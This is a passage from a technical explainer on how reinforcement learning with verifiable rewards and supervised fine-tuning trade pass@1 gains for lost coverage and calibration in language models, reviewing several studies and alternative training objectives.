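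A calibrated model also has good coverage, meaning that at least one of its samples is likely to be right. Suppose a scan could confirm the right diagnosis for the patient with abdominal pain. If the model always answers appendicitis, it is right 60% of the time, however often the doctor samples it. If it instead samples the three possible diagnoses at their probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, the chance that it gives the right one at least once is 46% with one sample, 68% with two and 96% with ten.

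### Supervised training on final answers

Chen, Raventós and colleagues found the same reversal when they fine-tuned the base model Llama-3-8B on MATH, a set of competition problems. They trained it on 12,000 problems, using the ordinary log loss, to write the final answer without any reasoning, and tested it on another 500. The table shows the test results after each epoch (one pass through the training data). The last column is for about 4,000 samples per problem.

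| Epoch | Pass@1 (%) | Pass@16 (%) | Pass@256 (%) | Pass@4k (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.4 | 30.0 | 65.2 | 82.5 |
| 2 | 5.3 | 31.4 | 64.5 | 80.0 |
| 3 | 6.5 | 28.7 | 54.5 | 79.2 |
| 4 | 7.4 | 22.9 | 44.5 | 63.0 |

Every epoch raised pass@1 and lowered both pass@256 and pass@4k. In a model with 70 billion parameters, pass@1 also rose over four epochs, from 5.9% to 7.9%, while pass@4k fell from 84.2% to 65.9%. This training was supervised, so the effect also occurs outside reinforcement learning.

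The researchers measured confidence as the probability of the model's greedy answer. On the test problems, these probabilities rose steadily over the four epochs, and by the end only a small portion of the highly confident answers were correct. More samples rarely help such a model, because most of them repeat the same wrong answer.

Log loss has this effect even though it heavily penalises a near-zero probability for the correct answer. In the two-problem example, the average log loss is 2.3 for the second model and infinite for the first. But training applies the loss only to the training problems, where repeated passes over one recorded answer per problem push the model towards full confidence. The model then stays confident on test problems without having learned their answers. Chen, Raventós and colleagues call minimising log loss equivalent to maximising pass@1, which is true of a single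 problem but not of an average over several, as their example shows.

Some of the lost coverage probably came from lucky guesses. The researchers also tested the smaller model on the 2024 AIME competition, where pass@4k fell from 80.5% to 35.8% over the four epochs. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so random guessing would solve about 98% of the problems given 4,000 attempts at each. For a model that writes no reasoning, pass@4k here mostly measures how widely it spreads its guesses. The same caution applies to MATH problems whose answers are small whole numbers.

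The researchers also looked for the training problems that reduce coverage. At two points in the first epoch, they took batches of problems that the model had not yet seen, grouped by the dataset's difficulty levels. They calculated how a small gradient step on each batch would change a loss based on pass@256 for the test problems. After 11% of the epoch, problems of every level helped. After 86%, problems of level 2 no longer helped, and problems of level 1, the easiest, made coverage worse. The model was already more confident on easy problems, so more training on them may have added little besides confidence. These calculations cover only single steps, so they suggest that dropping easy problems late in training would help but don't test it.

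The damage was much milder when the model learned to write out its reasoning. Pass@1 rose from 4.3% to 9.9% over five epochs. Pass@64 rose from 51.2% to 61.7% by the third epoch and then slipped to 60.9%, which could be sampling error. Confidence in the most common final answer also rose much less than in the first experiment. However, this test stopped at 64 samples, and the largest losses with direct answers appeared well beyond that.

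### Base models that overtake their trained versions

The loss of coverage is easier to see in models that write out their reasoning, which RLVR also trains. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025), Yue, Chen and colleagues trained the base model Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 competition problems from Omni-MATH, using GRPO with no KL penalty, and tested it on 821 others.

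| Training steps | Pass@1, training (%) | Pass@256, training (%) | Pass@1, test (%) | Pass@256, test (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

By the last checkpoint, pass@1 on the test problems had nearly tripled, but with 256 samples each, the trained model solved about 43 fewer problems than the base model did. Pass@256 also fell on the training problems, so a failure to generalise can't be the whole explanation. This is what one would expect if small groups of samples miss rare correct solutions while other updates make the model more certain.

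Yue and colleagues found the same crossing in released models from several families on mathematics and programming tests, and in an image-reasoning model they trained themselves. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model scored about nine points higher than its trained version at 128 samples. On AIME 2024, one RLVR model initially led its base model by nearly 30 points but fell behind after enough samples.

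They write that base models "consistently surpass" trained ones as k grows, but the results were less uniform in their comparison of six reinforcement learning algorithms. At 256 samples on the Omni-MATH test problems, three of the six were ahead of the base model by 0.1 to 0.6 points, or one to five problems. On the easier MATH500, all six were slightly ahead. The GRPO results here come from the 150-step checkpoint, so longer training might have changed the results for the other algorithms as well.

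When the researchers raised the temperature until the trained model's outputs had the same entropy as the base model's, pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's. Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.001 left pass@1 about the same and made pass@128 much lower. This is surprising, because the penalty is meant to keep the policy near the base model, but other work has also found such small coefficients too weak to preserve much.

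The sampling settings may exaggerate the loss. Yue and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.6 and, at each step, kept only the most likely tokens that together held 95% of the probability. Suppose two tokens lead to different solutions and training moves their probabilities from 80/20 to 96/4. At a temperature of 0.6, the second split becomes about 99.5/0.5, and the 95% rule removes the less likely token. The solution it leads to still has a probability of 4% in the model, but sampling with these settings will never produce it.

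Yue and colleagues conclude that RLVR makes the base model's existing solutions more likely but doesn't create new ones, so the base model limits what the trained model can solve. On AIME 2024, the base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. The trained model solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. In a stretch of about 50 programming problems, the trained model lost four that its starting model had solved and gained one. Distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's solutions, was the exception. A model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 scored well above its base model at every k.

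### Do lucky guesses explain the crossing?

Most mathematics benchmarks check only the final answer. If a model reaches the right number by faulty reasoning in 1% of its attempts, 256 attempts will include that number 92% of the time, and the problem will count as solved under pass@256. A base model that spreads its answers widely could gain more from this than a sharpened one.

In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) propose CoT-Pass@K, a stricter measure than pass@k that counts a sample only if both its reasoning and its answer are correct. They conclude that RLVR promotes correct reasoning even though the reward checks only the answer, and that their measure resolves the conflict between earlier findings.

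Yue and colleagues anticipated the objection and read the solutions to the hardest problems, those that a model solved in fewer than 5% of its attempts. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems, the base model produced at least one correct line of reasoning for 24 of the 25 such problems it solved, and the trained model did so for 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, after the researchers removed problems that a model could guess without reasoning, the base model did so for five of six problems (leaving out one unclear case) and the trained model for four of six.

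In these samples, the base model guessed no more often than the trained one. But the samples are small and don't include Minerva, where the base model led by nine points. The programming results are better evidence against the guessing explanation, because the curves crossed there too and a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of unit tests by luck. Guessing probably accounts for part, but not all, of the base model's lead on some mathematics benchmarks.

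### Gains hidden by larger losses

Researchers also disagree about what a fall in average pass@k shows. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) gives a rule for interpreting the curves. If pass@1 rises while pass@k at large k stays near or below the base model's, training has mainly shifted probability among solutions the base model already had. If previously unsolved problems become solvable with the same number of samples, training has expanded the range of problems the model can solve. According to the paper, ordinary RLVR should not expand this range, because a problem with no correct sample offers no successful reasoning to reinforce.

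Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2026) object in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* that a model can learn to solve some problems and lose the ability to solve others in the same training run. The average falls whenever the model loses more problems than it gains, even if the gains are real.

Yuan and colleagues start their explanation with how quickly pass@k saturates. RLVR often samples eight responses per problem. If one of the eight is correct, the estimated success rate is 1/8, and pass@256 at that rate differs from 1 by about 10⁻¹⁵. More training on the problem can still raise pass@1, but it adds almost nothing to pass@256 and keeps concentrating the model's probability. They call this overtraining, and argue that most updates in ordinary RLVR are overtraining with respect to pass@256, even in the first epoch.

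They tested this by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 epochs on about 7,500 MATH problems. The table shows average results across two harder benchmarks, OlympiadBench and MinervaMath.

| Training | Pass@1 (%) | Pass@256 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 26.5 | 79.7 |
| 5 epochs | 37.3 | 75.2 |
| 20 epochs | 37.7 | 70.6 |

The first five epochs produced almost all of the gain in pass@1 and lowered pass@256 by 4.5 points. The last 15 epochs added almost nothing to pass@1 and lowered pass@256 by another 4.6 points, so stopping early would have avoided only about half of the loss. Late epochs can still improve pass@1. With a variant that gives less weight to correct responses, going from five epochs to 20 raised pass@1 on MinervaMath from 36.0% to 38.9% and lowered pass@256 from 79.4% to 77.9%.

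To look for hidden gains, the researchers followed the problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts. Some became solvable early in training, but a larger number of other problems stopped being solvable. The newly solved problems are weaker evidence of a gain than they seem, because the measured result on a problem with no successes can't get worse. If the base model's true success rate on a problem is 0.5%, it fails all 256 attempts 28% of the time, and repeating the test without any training would produce at least one success 72% of the time.

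Yuan and colleagues work out how many successes it takes to rule out such accidents. If the success rate hasn't changed and the two rounds of 256 samples contain c successes in total, the chance that all of them fall in the second round is

C(256, c) / C(512, c)

This is 50% for one success, about 3% for five, and below 1% for seven. Going from no successes to one is therefore very weak evidence that a problem has become easier for the model, while going from none to seven makes it almost certain.

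In a second experiment, the researchers changed the training to update the model only on problems with no success in eight samples, and pass@256 rose above the base model's on the harder benchmarks. Training only on problems with more successes led to larger declines. Ordinary GRPO learns nothing from a group of eight failures, but this version gave each failure a reward of −1, which lowers the probability of the sampled wrong answers and leaves more probability for other answers, including correct ones not yet sampled.

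However, the base model can sometimes solve some of these problems. If it solves a problem in 5% of attempts, it will almost certainly succeed at least once in 256 attempts, but it will fail all of eight attempts 66% of the time. The rise in pass@256 may therefore come partly from solutions that the base model already produced occasionally.

Much of the disagreement is about what counts as a new ability. A softmax gives every possible response some probability, so a problem that is "unsolvable" in 256 attempts just has a success rate well below 1 in 256. If training raises that rate from 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 50, Yuan and colleagues can call it an expansion of what the model can solve. Yue and colleagues could reply that the solution was already in the base model's distribution, and they acknowledge that an astronomically large number of samples would solve any problem. For someone who can run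 only a few hundred attempts, training makes the problem solvable in practice.

Both papers agree that ordinary RLVR lowers coverage overall. The paper that presents evidence for overtraining acknowledges that this evidence comes from one training set, models of about 7 billion parameters and a single run per method.

### Where the losses fall

Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, calls the crossing "pass@k inversion" and sorts problems by the base model's success rate to find which ones cause it. The most important group, which Zhou calls boundary prompts, has a success rate below 10% but a pass@256 above 40%, which requires a success rate of at least about 0.2%. The base model usually fails such a problem in one attempt but often solves it within a few hundred.

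Sharpening does little harm on easy problems, where the most likely answer is already correct, or on problems the base model almost never solves, where there is little coverage to lose. It can do the most harm on boundary prompts, which the model solves only occasionally. Small groups of samples usually miss the rare correct solutions to these prompts, while updates on other prompts make the model more certain in general. A rare solution can therefore disappear before training has reinforced it.

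Zhou trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO three times and examined 3,000 prompts, using separate samples to sort the prompts and to measure pass@256. On boundary prompts, pass@256 fell by an average of 39 points. It fell by 16 points in a single run that Zhou stopped early, at the same pass@1 as the full run, which fits the overtraining account.

To test the diagnosis, Zhou then applied GRPO only to prompts that the base model had solved at least once in eight attempts, and kept the model close to the base model on the rest. Pass@256 on boundary prompts no longer fell. On the Omni-MATH test problems, pass@256 reached 73.0%, compared with 68.3% for ordinary GRPO and 69.1% for the base model. Pass@1 was 29.0%, compared with 25.1% for ordinary GRPO.

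Yuan and colleagues trained only on problems without a success, which is nearly the opposite of Zhou's approach of protecting such problems from training, yet both report better coverage. These results can be compatible, because the first method pushes the model away from its wrong answers and the second preserves what it could already do. But they don't settle whether a developer should train on the hardest problems or leave them alone.

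Some of Zhou's numbers also need explaining. Zhou's tables list 654 boundary prompts that the base model solved and the GRPO model lost, but only 201 lost prompts in total. The pass@1 and pass@256 results for the base model and one of the GRPO runs are identical to those of Yue and colleagues on both benchmarks, so they should not count as an independent replication. The overall fall of 0.8 points with GRPO is about as large as the variation between runs.

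Zhou presents the work as a study of a mechanism and states its limits. It covers one model family and two mathematics benchmarks, with three runs of the main comparison and one of each alternative. The theory assumes that each problem has a single family of correct solutions and that the check makes no errors. Zhou did not follow individual solutions through training, so the account of how they disappear is inferred from the final models.

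### Who bears the loss

The loss affects people who can recognise a correct answer. A programmer with unit tests can run 200 candidate programs and keep the one that passes, and a mathematician with a proof checker can do the same with proofs. Repeated sampling helps them most on boundary prompts. The same is true for developers who collect verified solutions to train the next model.

The number of samples needed before the base model is the better choice varies a good deal. The table gives Yuan and colleagues' results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B before and after GRPO. AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so small differences there mean little.

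| Samples | MATH-500, base (%) | MATH-500, GRPO (%) | AIME 2025, base (%) | AIME 2025, GRPO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64.5 | 77.5 | 7.4 | 10.8 |
| 4 | 83.8 | 84.6 | 16.0 | 19.1 |
| 16 | 90.8 | 88.3 | 26.4 | 26.3 |
| 64 | 94.0 | 91.0 | 36.9 | 36.2 |
| 256 | 96.2 | 93.0 | 53.3 | 46.7 |

On MATH-500, the base model is ahead by the eighth sample. In Zhou's tests on Omni-MATH, the GRPO model was still three points ahead at 64 samples. A user who has a checker but can draw only a few samples may therefore do better with the trained model.

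People who take one answer generally gain from the training. On the same two benchmarks, GRPO raised their chance of a correct answer by 13 and three points. Some of that gain may come from changes in how the model presents its answers, since Yuan and colleagues found that presentation caused some of the base model's apparent errors. A majority vote doesn't benefit much from rare solutions either, because an answer that appears in 5% of samples seldom wins.

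Even users without a checker can lose useful evidence of uncertainty. If a model gives appendicitis in 12 of 20 samples and a kidney stone in six, the disagreement is a reason to order another test. If the model gives appendicitis in all 20 samples after training, users no longer see that disagreement, even though the diagnosis is as doubtful as before.

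## Training for success in several attempts

A developer who expects users to draw k samples and check them can train the model for pass@k instead of pass@1. On a single prompt, pass@k levels off quickly as the probability p that one sample is correct rises. Raising p from 0.5 to 0.9 adds 0.4 to pass@1 but only 0.001 to pass@10. Once the model solves a prompt half the time, training for pass@10 therefore gives almost no reward for concentrating its probability further.

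### A supervised loss for coverage

Chen, Raventós and colleagues, who found that fine-tuning with log loss lowers coverage, propose a different loss called direct coverage optimisation. If the recorded answer to a training problem has probability p, the loss is

−log(1 − (1 − p)^N)

where N is the number of attempts the developer plans for. This is the negative log of the probability that N samples include the recorded answer, and N = 1 gives the ordinary log loss. The gradient is the gradient of the log loss multiplied by

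F = N × p × (1 − p)^(N − 1) / (1 − (1 − p)^N)

This factor is close to 1 when p is far below 1/N and close to 0 when p is far above it. For N = 256, 1/N is about 0.4%.

| Probability of the recorded answer | F at N = 256 |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.88 |
| 0.4% | 0.57 |
| 1% | 0.21 |
| 5% | 0.00003 |

The loss has almost no effect on an answer once its probability is several times 1/N. Many examples in a batch then contribute almost nothing, so Chen and colleagues replace those whose factor falls below a threshold.

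Llama-3-8B was trained with this loss to write final answers to MATH problems without reasoning. After four epochs with N = 256, the model was much less confident in its greedy answers than after training with log loss. Models did best when the number of test attempts was close to the N in their loss. The log-loss model fell behind with many attempts, and models trained for a large N did poorly with few.

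When the model writes out its reasoning, p is the total probability of every derivation that reaches the answer. That sum is infeasible to compute, so Chen and colleagues estimate it from samples. The table compares log loss with the version that uses this estimate, at N = 64.

| Epoch | Loss | Pass@1 (%) | Pass@16 (%) | Pass@64 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Log loss | 4.3 | 30.2 | 51.2 |
| 1 | Coverage | 5.0 | 34.2 | 55.3 |
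| 3 | Log loss | 9.0 | 41.6 | 61.7 |
| 3 | Coverage | 8.3 | 42.6 | 63.1 |
| 5 | Log loss | 9.9 | 40.9 | 60.9 |
| 5 | Coverage | 7.8 | 42.8 | 64.3 |

After one epoch, the coverage loss was ahead at every number of attempts. By the fifth epoch, it was 3.4 points ahead at 64 attempts but 2.1 points behind at one attempt.

*Compute Aligned Training* (Ousherovitch and Tewari, 2026) reports a similar trade-off with another model, Mistral-7B. Training for N = 64 raised pass@64 on MATH from 59.8% to 67.6% and lowered pass@1 from 15.8% to 13.5%. Each figure has a standard error of about two points, so the gain is much clearer than the loss. The model wrote no reasoning in this test, so part of the gain may come from guessing a wider range of numbers.

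They also derive a loss for majority voting, which is more useful to people who cannot check answers. It counts a vote as correct once the correct answer receives a fixed number of votes, and it stops raising that answer's probability when the answer is likely to reach that number. Their best model raised the accuracy of a 64-sample vote from 23.9% to 26.2%, but this difference is within sampling error.

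### Searching for proofs

Formal theorem proving suits these methods because a proof assistant can check every attempt. The model proposes one step at a time, and the proof assistant either rejects the step or returns what remains to be proved. Chen and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on proofs in the language Lean and gave it about 4,000 attempts per theorem. Applying the coverage loss to whole proofs, with N also about 4,000, raised the success rate on the MiniF2F benchmark only from 37.4% to 38.7%.

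They then applied the loss to each step separately, with a much smaller N. With N = 8, the loss stops raising a step's probability once it is well above 1/8, so the model keeps roughly eight options open at each step. A four-step proof then has a probability of about 1 in 8⁴, or 1 in 4,096, so 4,000 attempts could find it. With N = 32, even a three-step proof has a probability of only about 1 in 33,000. A large N therefore helps to find short proofs with an unusual step, while a small N helps to find longer proofs made of likely steps.

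No single value of N made much difference. The best success rates were 39.5% on MiniF2F and 56.5% on theorems from Lean's mathematics library, where log loss gave 55.6%. Pooling the attempts of five models, trained with N from 1 to 32, raised the rates to 43.6% and 62.2%, compared with 39.5% and 57.0% for the log-loss model with the same total number of attempts. The models' different search patterns probably explain some of this gain, but pooling any five separately trained models might also have helped.

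### Rewards that depend on the whole group

In reinforcement learning, p is unknown and the algorithm has to work from samples. If c of n samples are correct, the usual unbiased estimate of pass@k, 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k), gives 1 − 15/70, or about 0.79, for n = 8, c = 2 and k = 4. Walder and Karkhanis (2025), in *Pass@K Policy Optimization*, derive an unbiased estimate of the gradient of pass@k, which they obtain by changing the rewards:

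- correct response: k/n
- wrong response: (k/n) × (1 − C(n − 1 − c, k − 1) / C(n − 1, k − 1))

In the example, a correct response gets a reward of 0.5 and a wrong one gets 0.36. The wrong response gets a reward because 71% of the four-sample sets that include it also include a correct response. If five or more of the eight samples are correct, every set of four includes a correct one, so all eight responses get 0.5 and the rewards no longer favour the correct ones.

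The experiments used a less noisy version, in which a response gets credit only for sets where it is the only correct one. If two of eight samples are correct, each is the only correct one in 20 of the 70 possible sets, so each gets a credit of 0.29. Wrong responses get none. The method also works for graded rewards, such as the share of unit tests a program passes, if the best reward in each set replaces success.

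Averaged over many samples, the gradient of pass@k on a prompt is the gradient of pass@1 multiplied by

k(1 − p)^(k − 1)

Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng (2025), in *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization*, point out that (1 − p)^(k − 1) is the probability that the other k − 1 attempts all fail, the only case in which one more success matters. At k = 4, the weight is 2.9 for a prompt with p = 0.1 and 0.004 for one with p = 0.9, so the harder prompt counts 729 times as much. Yuan and colleagues also favored harder problems, but with a sharp cutoff, training only on those with no success in eight samples.

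Walder and Karkhanis trained two models with 16 samples per prompt and tested them on MATH and on HumanEval, a set of programming problems. The table compares training for one attempt with training for eight.

| Model and test | Pass@1 (%), trained for k = 1 | Pass@1 (%), trained for k = 8 | Pass@16 (%), trained for k = 1 | Pass@16 (%), trained for k = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, MATH | 22.2 | 20.7 | 42.6 | 48.4 |
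| Llama 3.1 8B, MATH | 51.2 | 48.6 | 56.8 | 61.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B, HumanEval | 37.7 | 35.8 | 61.0 | 71.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, HumanEval | 67.4 | 63.6 | 72.8 | 79.3 |

Training for eight attempts raised pass@16 by 5 to 11 points and lowered pass@1 by 1.5 to 4 points. Smaller differences in the results are less reliable. On any prompt, each extra attempt adds no more to the chance of success than the one before it, so pass@4 can exceed pass@2 by at most twice the gap between pass@2 and pass@1. For the Llama model trained for one attempt and tested on HumanEval, the gap between pass@1 and pass@2 is 0.07 points, so pass@4 should exceed pass@2 by at most 0.14 points. The reported difference is 1.8 points. This could happen if each pass@k was estimated from separate samples, with standard errors of about 0.8 points.

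On harder tasks, pass@k training can improve pass@1 too. Walder and Karkhanis trained the same models on an easy subset of ARC-AGI-1, a collection of puzzles about coloured grids. When trained for one attempt, Gemma reached a pass@1 of only 2% and a pass@16 of 8%. When trained for eight, it reached 27% and 45%. Training for one attempt had stalled with most of the puzzles unsolved, so there was little single-attempt accuracy to lose.

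### Approximating log loss from samples

*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) combines pass@k for many values of k in one objective. It starts from the series

log p = −[(1 − p) + (1 − p)²/2 + (1 − p)³/3 + …]

Since (1 − p)^k is the probability that k attempts all fail, the gradient is

gradient of log p = gradient of pass@1 + ½ × gradient of pass@2 + ⅓ × gradient of pass@3 + …

We can check this with the weights above. Dividing k(1 − p)^(k − 1) by k leaves (1 − p)^(k − 1). Summed over all k ≥ 1, these terms equal 1/p, which is the derivative of log p. Ordinary reinforcement learning keeps only the k = 1 term.

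Ordinary policy gradients sum the gradients of the log probabilities of the correct responses and divide by the number of samples N. The new method divides by the number of correct responses instead, and the paper proves that the result is, on average, the sum of the first N terms of the series. Drawing more samples therefore brings the objective closer to log p, whereas in ordinary reinforcement learning it only reduces noise.

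The method subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides the result by that mean, whereas GRPO divides by the standard deviation. If two of eight responses are correct, the correct ones get an advantage of +3 and the wrong ones get −1. If seven are correct, the advantages are +0.14 and −1, compared with +0.38 and −2.65 under GRPO.

These choices determine how much weight each prompt gets.

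| Objective | p = 0.01 | p = 0.1 | p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass@1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GRPO | 10.1 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| Pass@8 | 7.5 | 3.8 | 0.0000008 |
| First 16 terms of log p | 14.9 | 8.1 | 1.1 |
| Log p | 100 | 10 | 1.1 |

GRPO gives the same weight to a prompt that the model solves 90% of the time as to one it solves 10% of the time. Pass@8 gives the easier prompt almost no weight. Maximum likelihood gives the harder prompt more weight, but still gives a weight of at least 1 to every prompt the model can already solve.

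The paper first tests the method on image classification, where the exact log loss can be computed for comparison. With enough samples, the new method closely matched training with log loss, while ordinary policy gradients made little progress from a low starting accuracy. On a maze task with a million training mazes, the new method did better with 4 samples per maze than ordinary policy gradients did with 128, and better with 16 than GRPO did with 128.

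The main comparison for language models used Qwen3 base models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, trained on about 50,000 mathematics problems. On four benchmarks, the new method's pass@1 was similar to or higher than GRPO's. Its pass@k was higher than both GRPO's and the base model's in seven of the eight combinations of model and benchmark. With a perfect checker, it needed 2.3 to 19.2 times fewer samples than GRPO to reach the same coverage.

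The method also learned more slowly in one test. A 360-million-parameter model trained on GSM8K with GRPO reached its best pass@1 after about 10 epochs. The new method took about 30 epochs to overtake GRPO, but it then kept improving and lost much less coverage. A developer with a small training budget might have stopped before seeing any advantage.

Zheng (2026) argues that maximum likelihood is not always the best choice. *RL2ML* considers weights of p^(−γ), where p is a prompt's success rate, γ = 0 gives ordinary reinforcement learning, and γ = 1 gives maximum likelihood. The best γ depends on the developer's chosen measure, how easily each prompt's success rate changes, and how much noise comes from giving rare successes large weights. Zheng also warns that a larger γ increases the size of the updates, so when objectives are compared at the same learning rate, an improvement due to larger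 steps can be wrongly credited to the objective.

### Choosing the number of attempts

Pass@k training requires a developer to choose k before knowing how people will use the model. In the experiments on MATH, no value of k was best both for a single attempt and for many.

Changing k during training can help. Walder and Karkhanis trained a model to succeed within eight attempts for the first 1,500 steps, then to succeed in one. Compared with training for one attempt throughout, this gave higher pass@k for every k above 1 and no loss in pass@1. The model finds more solutions in the first phase, then becomes more likely to give a correct one on its first attempt.

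Being able to sample more than k responses per prompt also matters. If the number of samples, n, equals k, there is only one set of k samples and the gradient estimate is noisy. An earlier method that requires n to equal k, trained for 16 attempts from 16 samples, gave Gemma a pass@16 of 44.8% on MATH. Training for eight attempts from 16 samples gave 48.4%.

### Interference between prompts

*Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training* (Barakat, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) explains that pass@k training can lower pass@1 because of conflicts between prompts. On any single prompt, both metrics rise with p, the probability that one attempt succeeds, so their gradients point in the same direction. But all prompts share the model's parameters, so an update that helps with one can hurt another.

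Suppose a model solves nine easy prompts with probability 0.9 each and a hard prompt with probability 0.1. An update raises the probability for the hard prompt to 0.12 and lowers it for each easy prompt to 0.895. Average pass@1 falls by 0.25 percentage points, but average pass@8 rises by 0.7 points because the model still solves the easy prompts almost every time when it has eight attempts. Average pass@8 would rise even if the probability for each easy prompt fell to 0.5, which would reduce average pass@1 from 0.82 to 0.46. The log p objective would improve under the first change but worsen under the second.

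Barakat and colleagues express this as a condition on the gradients. For each prompt, they calculate an agreement score, the dot product of its pass@1 gradient with the average pass@1 gradient over all prompts. A small step along the pass@k gradient lowers pass@1 if the average of

k(1 − p)^(k − 1) × agreement score

is negative. This requires some prompts with negative scores, and those prompts must have enough weight to outweigh the rest. If they are the hardest ones, a large enough k produces a conflict. If the hard prompts agree with the others, pass@k training can raise both measures.

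They found negative scores on hard MATH problems in two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the average score over 86 hard and 464 easy problems was positive but became negative with the pass@k weights. The test left out medium-difficulty problems, so the conflict is probably weaker in an ordinary training set.

Their training experiment is more convincing. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct for pass@8 in five separate runs and tested it on 500 other problems. Pass@8 rose from 83.8% to 85.5%, and pass@1 fell from 70.1% to 67.7%. This is a drop from the model's own starting level, whereas Walder and Karkhanis compared two trained models. The cosine similarity between the two gradients was slightly positive at the start (0.03), turned negative by the first checkpoint, and reached −0.25 at the end. The timing fits the explanation, but removing the interfering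 prompts and checking whether pass@1 recovers would test it directly.

### The best distribution for two attempts

These objectives reduce sharpening, but that alone doesn't make a model calibrated. For the patient whose diagnosis is 60% appendicitis, 30% kidney stone and 10% bowel infection, suppose a scan can confirm the right diagnosis and the model has two independent attempts. If q_i is the probability that the model gives diagnosis i and p_i is now the probability that diagnosis i is correct, the chance of success is the sum of

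p_i × (1 − (1 − q_i)²)

Adding probability to diagnosis i raises this sum at the rate 2p_i(1 − q_i), which falls as q_i grows. At the optimum, all diagnoses with nonzero probability have the same rate, and no other diagnosis has a higher one. The optimum is therefore 2/3 for appendicitis, 1/3 for kidney stone and 0 for bowel infection. At these values, the rate is 0.4 for both appendicitis and kidney stone, and 0.2 for bowel infection.

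This distribution succeeds 70% of the time, compared with 68% for sampling at 60/30/10 and 60% for always answering appendicitis. It is less sharp than the best distribution for one attempt, but its confidence in appendicitis is still too high and it leaves out a diagnosis that is correct for one patient in ten. (A written list of appendicitis and kidney stone would succeed 90% of the time, because independent samples often repeat the same diagnosis.)

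The same calculation gives different answers for other objectives. It assumes that training includes many patients with this record, each with one recorded diagnosis.

| Objective | Best probabilities (%) |
|---|---|
| Pass@1 | 100 / 0 / 0 |
| Pass@2 | 67 / 33 / 0 |
| Pass@4 | 51 / 38 / 11 |
| Pass@10 | 39 / 35 / 26 |
| Coverage loss, N = 2 | 53 / 34 / 13 |
| Maximum likelihood, 8 samples | 68 / 32 / 0 |
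| Maximum likelihood, 16 samples | 62 / 31 / 7 |
| Log loss | 60 / 30 / 10 |

As k grows, the best distribution for pass@k moves from certainty towards an even split and never equals 60/30/10. At k = 10, the model would be underconfident in appendicitis. The coverage loss is the same as log loss at N = 1, so every larger N makes the model underconfident. At N = 256, the best split is almost exactly even.

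Maximum likelihood reinforcement learning is the exception. As the number of samples grows, its objective approaches the log loss on final answers, which is lowest at the true probabilities. Agreement among samples would then be a calibrated measure of confidence, even for a model that reasons before it answers. With eight samples per prompt, the method still omits bowel infection, but with 16 it comes close to the true probabilities. The paper's main experiments measure accuracy and coverage but not calibration.

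### What the confidence bounds assume

Chen and colleagues prove limits on how confident the best policy for N attempts can be in its top answer. They rank the answers to each problem by the model's confidence. Let p_1 be the share of problems on which the top-ranked answer is correct, and p_2 the share for the second. In its simplest form, the upper bound on confidence in the top answer is

R / (1 + R), where R = (p_1/p_2)^(1/(N − 1))

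With p_1 = 0.6 and p_2 = 0.3, the upper bound is 0.67 for two attempts and 0.52 for ten. A separate lower bound for two attempts is 0.59, so the optimum of 2/3 is at the top of the permitted range. With one attempt the lower bound is 1, which is the known result that maximising pass@1 requires certainty.

The lemmas assume that the model is approximately "well calibrated" in a weaker sense than usual, which requires only that answers with higher confidence are at least as likely to be correct as those with lower confidence. For the patient, a model satisfies this assumption whether it gives the three diagnoses probabilities of 98%, 1.5% and 0.5% or 35%, 33% and 32%. The lemmas therefore apply to models that rank their answers correctly, and they don't show that the best policy's confidence matches its accuracy.

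### Problems with one known answer

On a mathematics problem with one known answer, pass@k rises with the probability p of a correct attempt for every k, so it is highest at p = 1. The coverage loss and maximum likelihood have the same optimum. If the model can solve every training problem without getting worse at others, complete confidence is optimal under all these objectives, and none of them directly trains the model to be less certain on a new problem that it can't solve.

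In practice, training stops before it reaches that optimum, and the objectives differ in how strongly they raise the probability of the correct answer before then. Pass@k and the coverage loss have little further effect once the model is likely to solve a problem within the planned number of attempts. This probably explains why Chen and colleagues found lower confidence on test problems, and it may prevent some overconfidence. But the point at which the effect fades depends on the number of attempts, not on the model's accuracy. With N = 256, once the correct answer has a probability of 5%, the coverage loss does almost nothing to raise it further, even if the model could learn to give that answer every time.

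## Restoring calibration after training

How to repair a model that is already overconfident depends on what its training changed. If training only exaggerated the differences in probability between answers, rescaling the probabilities may be enough. If it also changed how the answers rank, only changing the weights can undo that.

### Dividing the logits by a temperature

To correct a model's confidence, temperature scaling divides every logit by a number T before the softmax. Sampling software uses the same division to vary a model's replies. With two options, the division raises the odds to the power 1/T. If a model gives 99% to one option and 1% to the other, the odds are 99 to 1. At T = 2.5 they become 99^0.4, or about 6.3 to 1, which is an 86/14 split. A 60/40 split becomes 54/46 at the same temperature.

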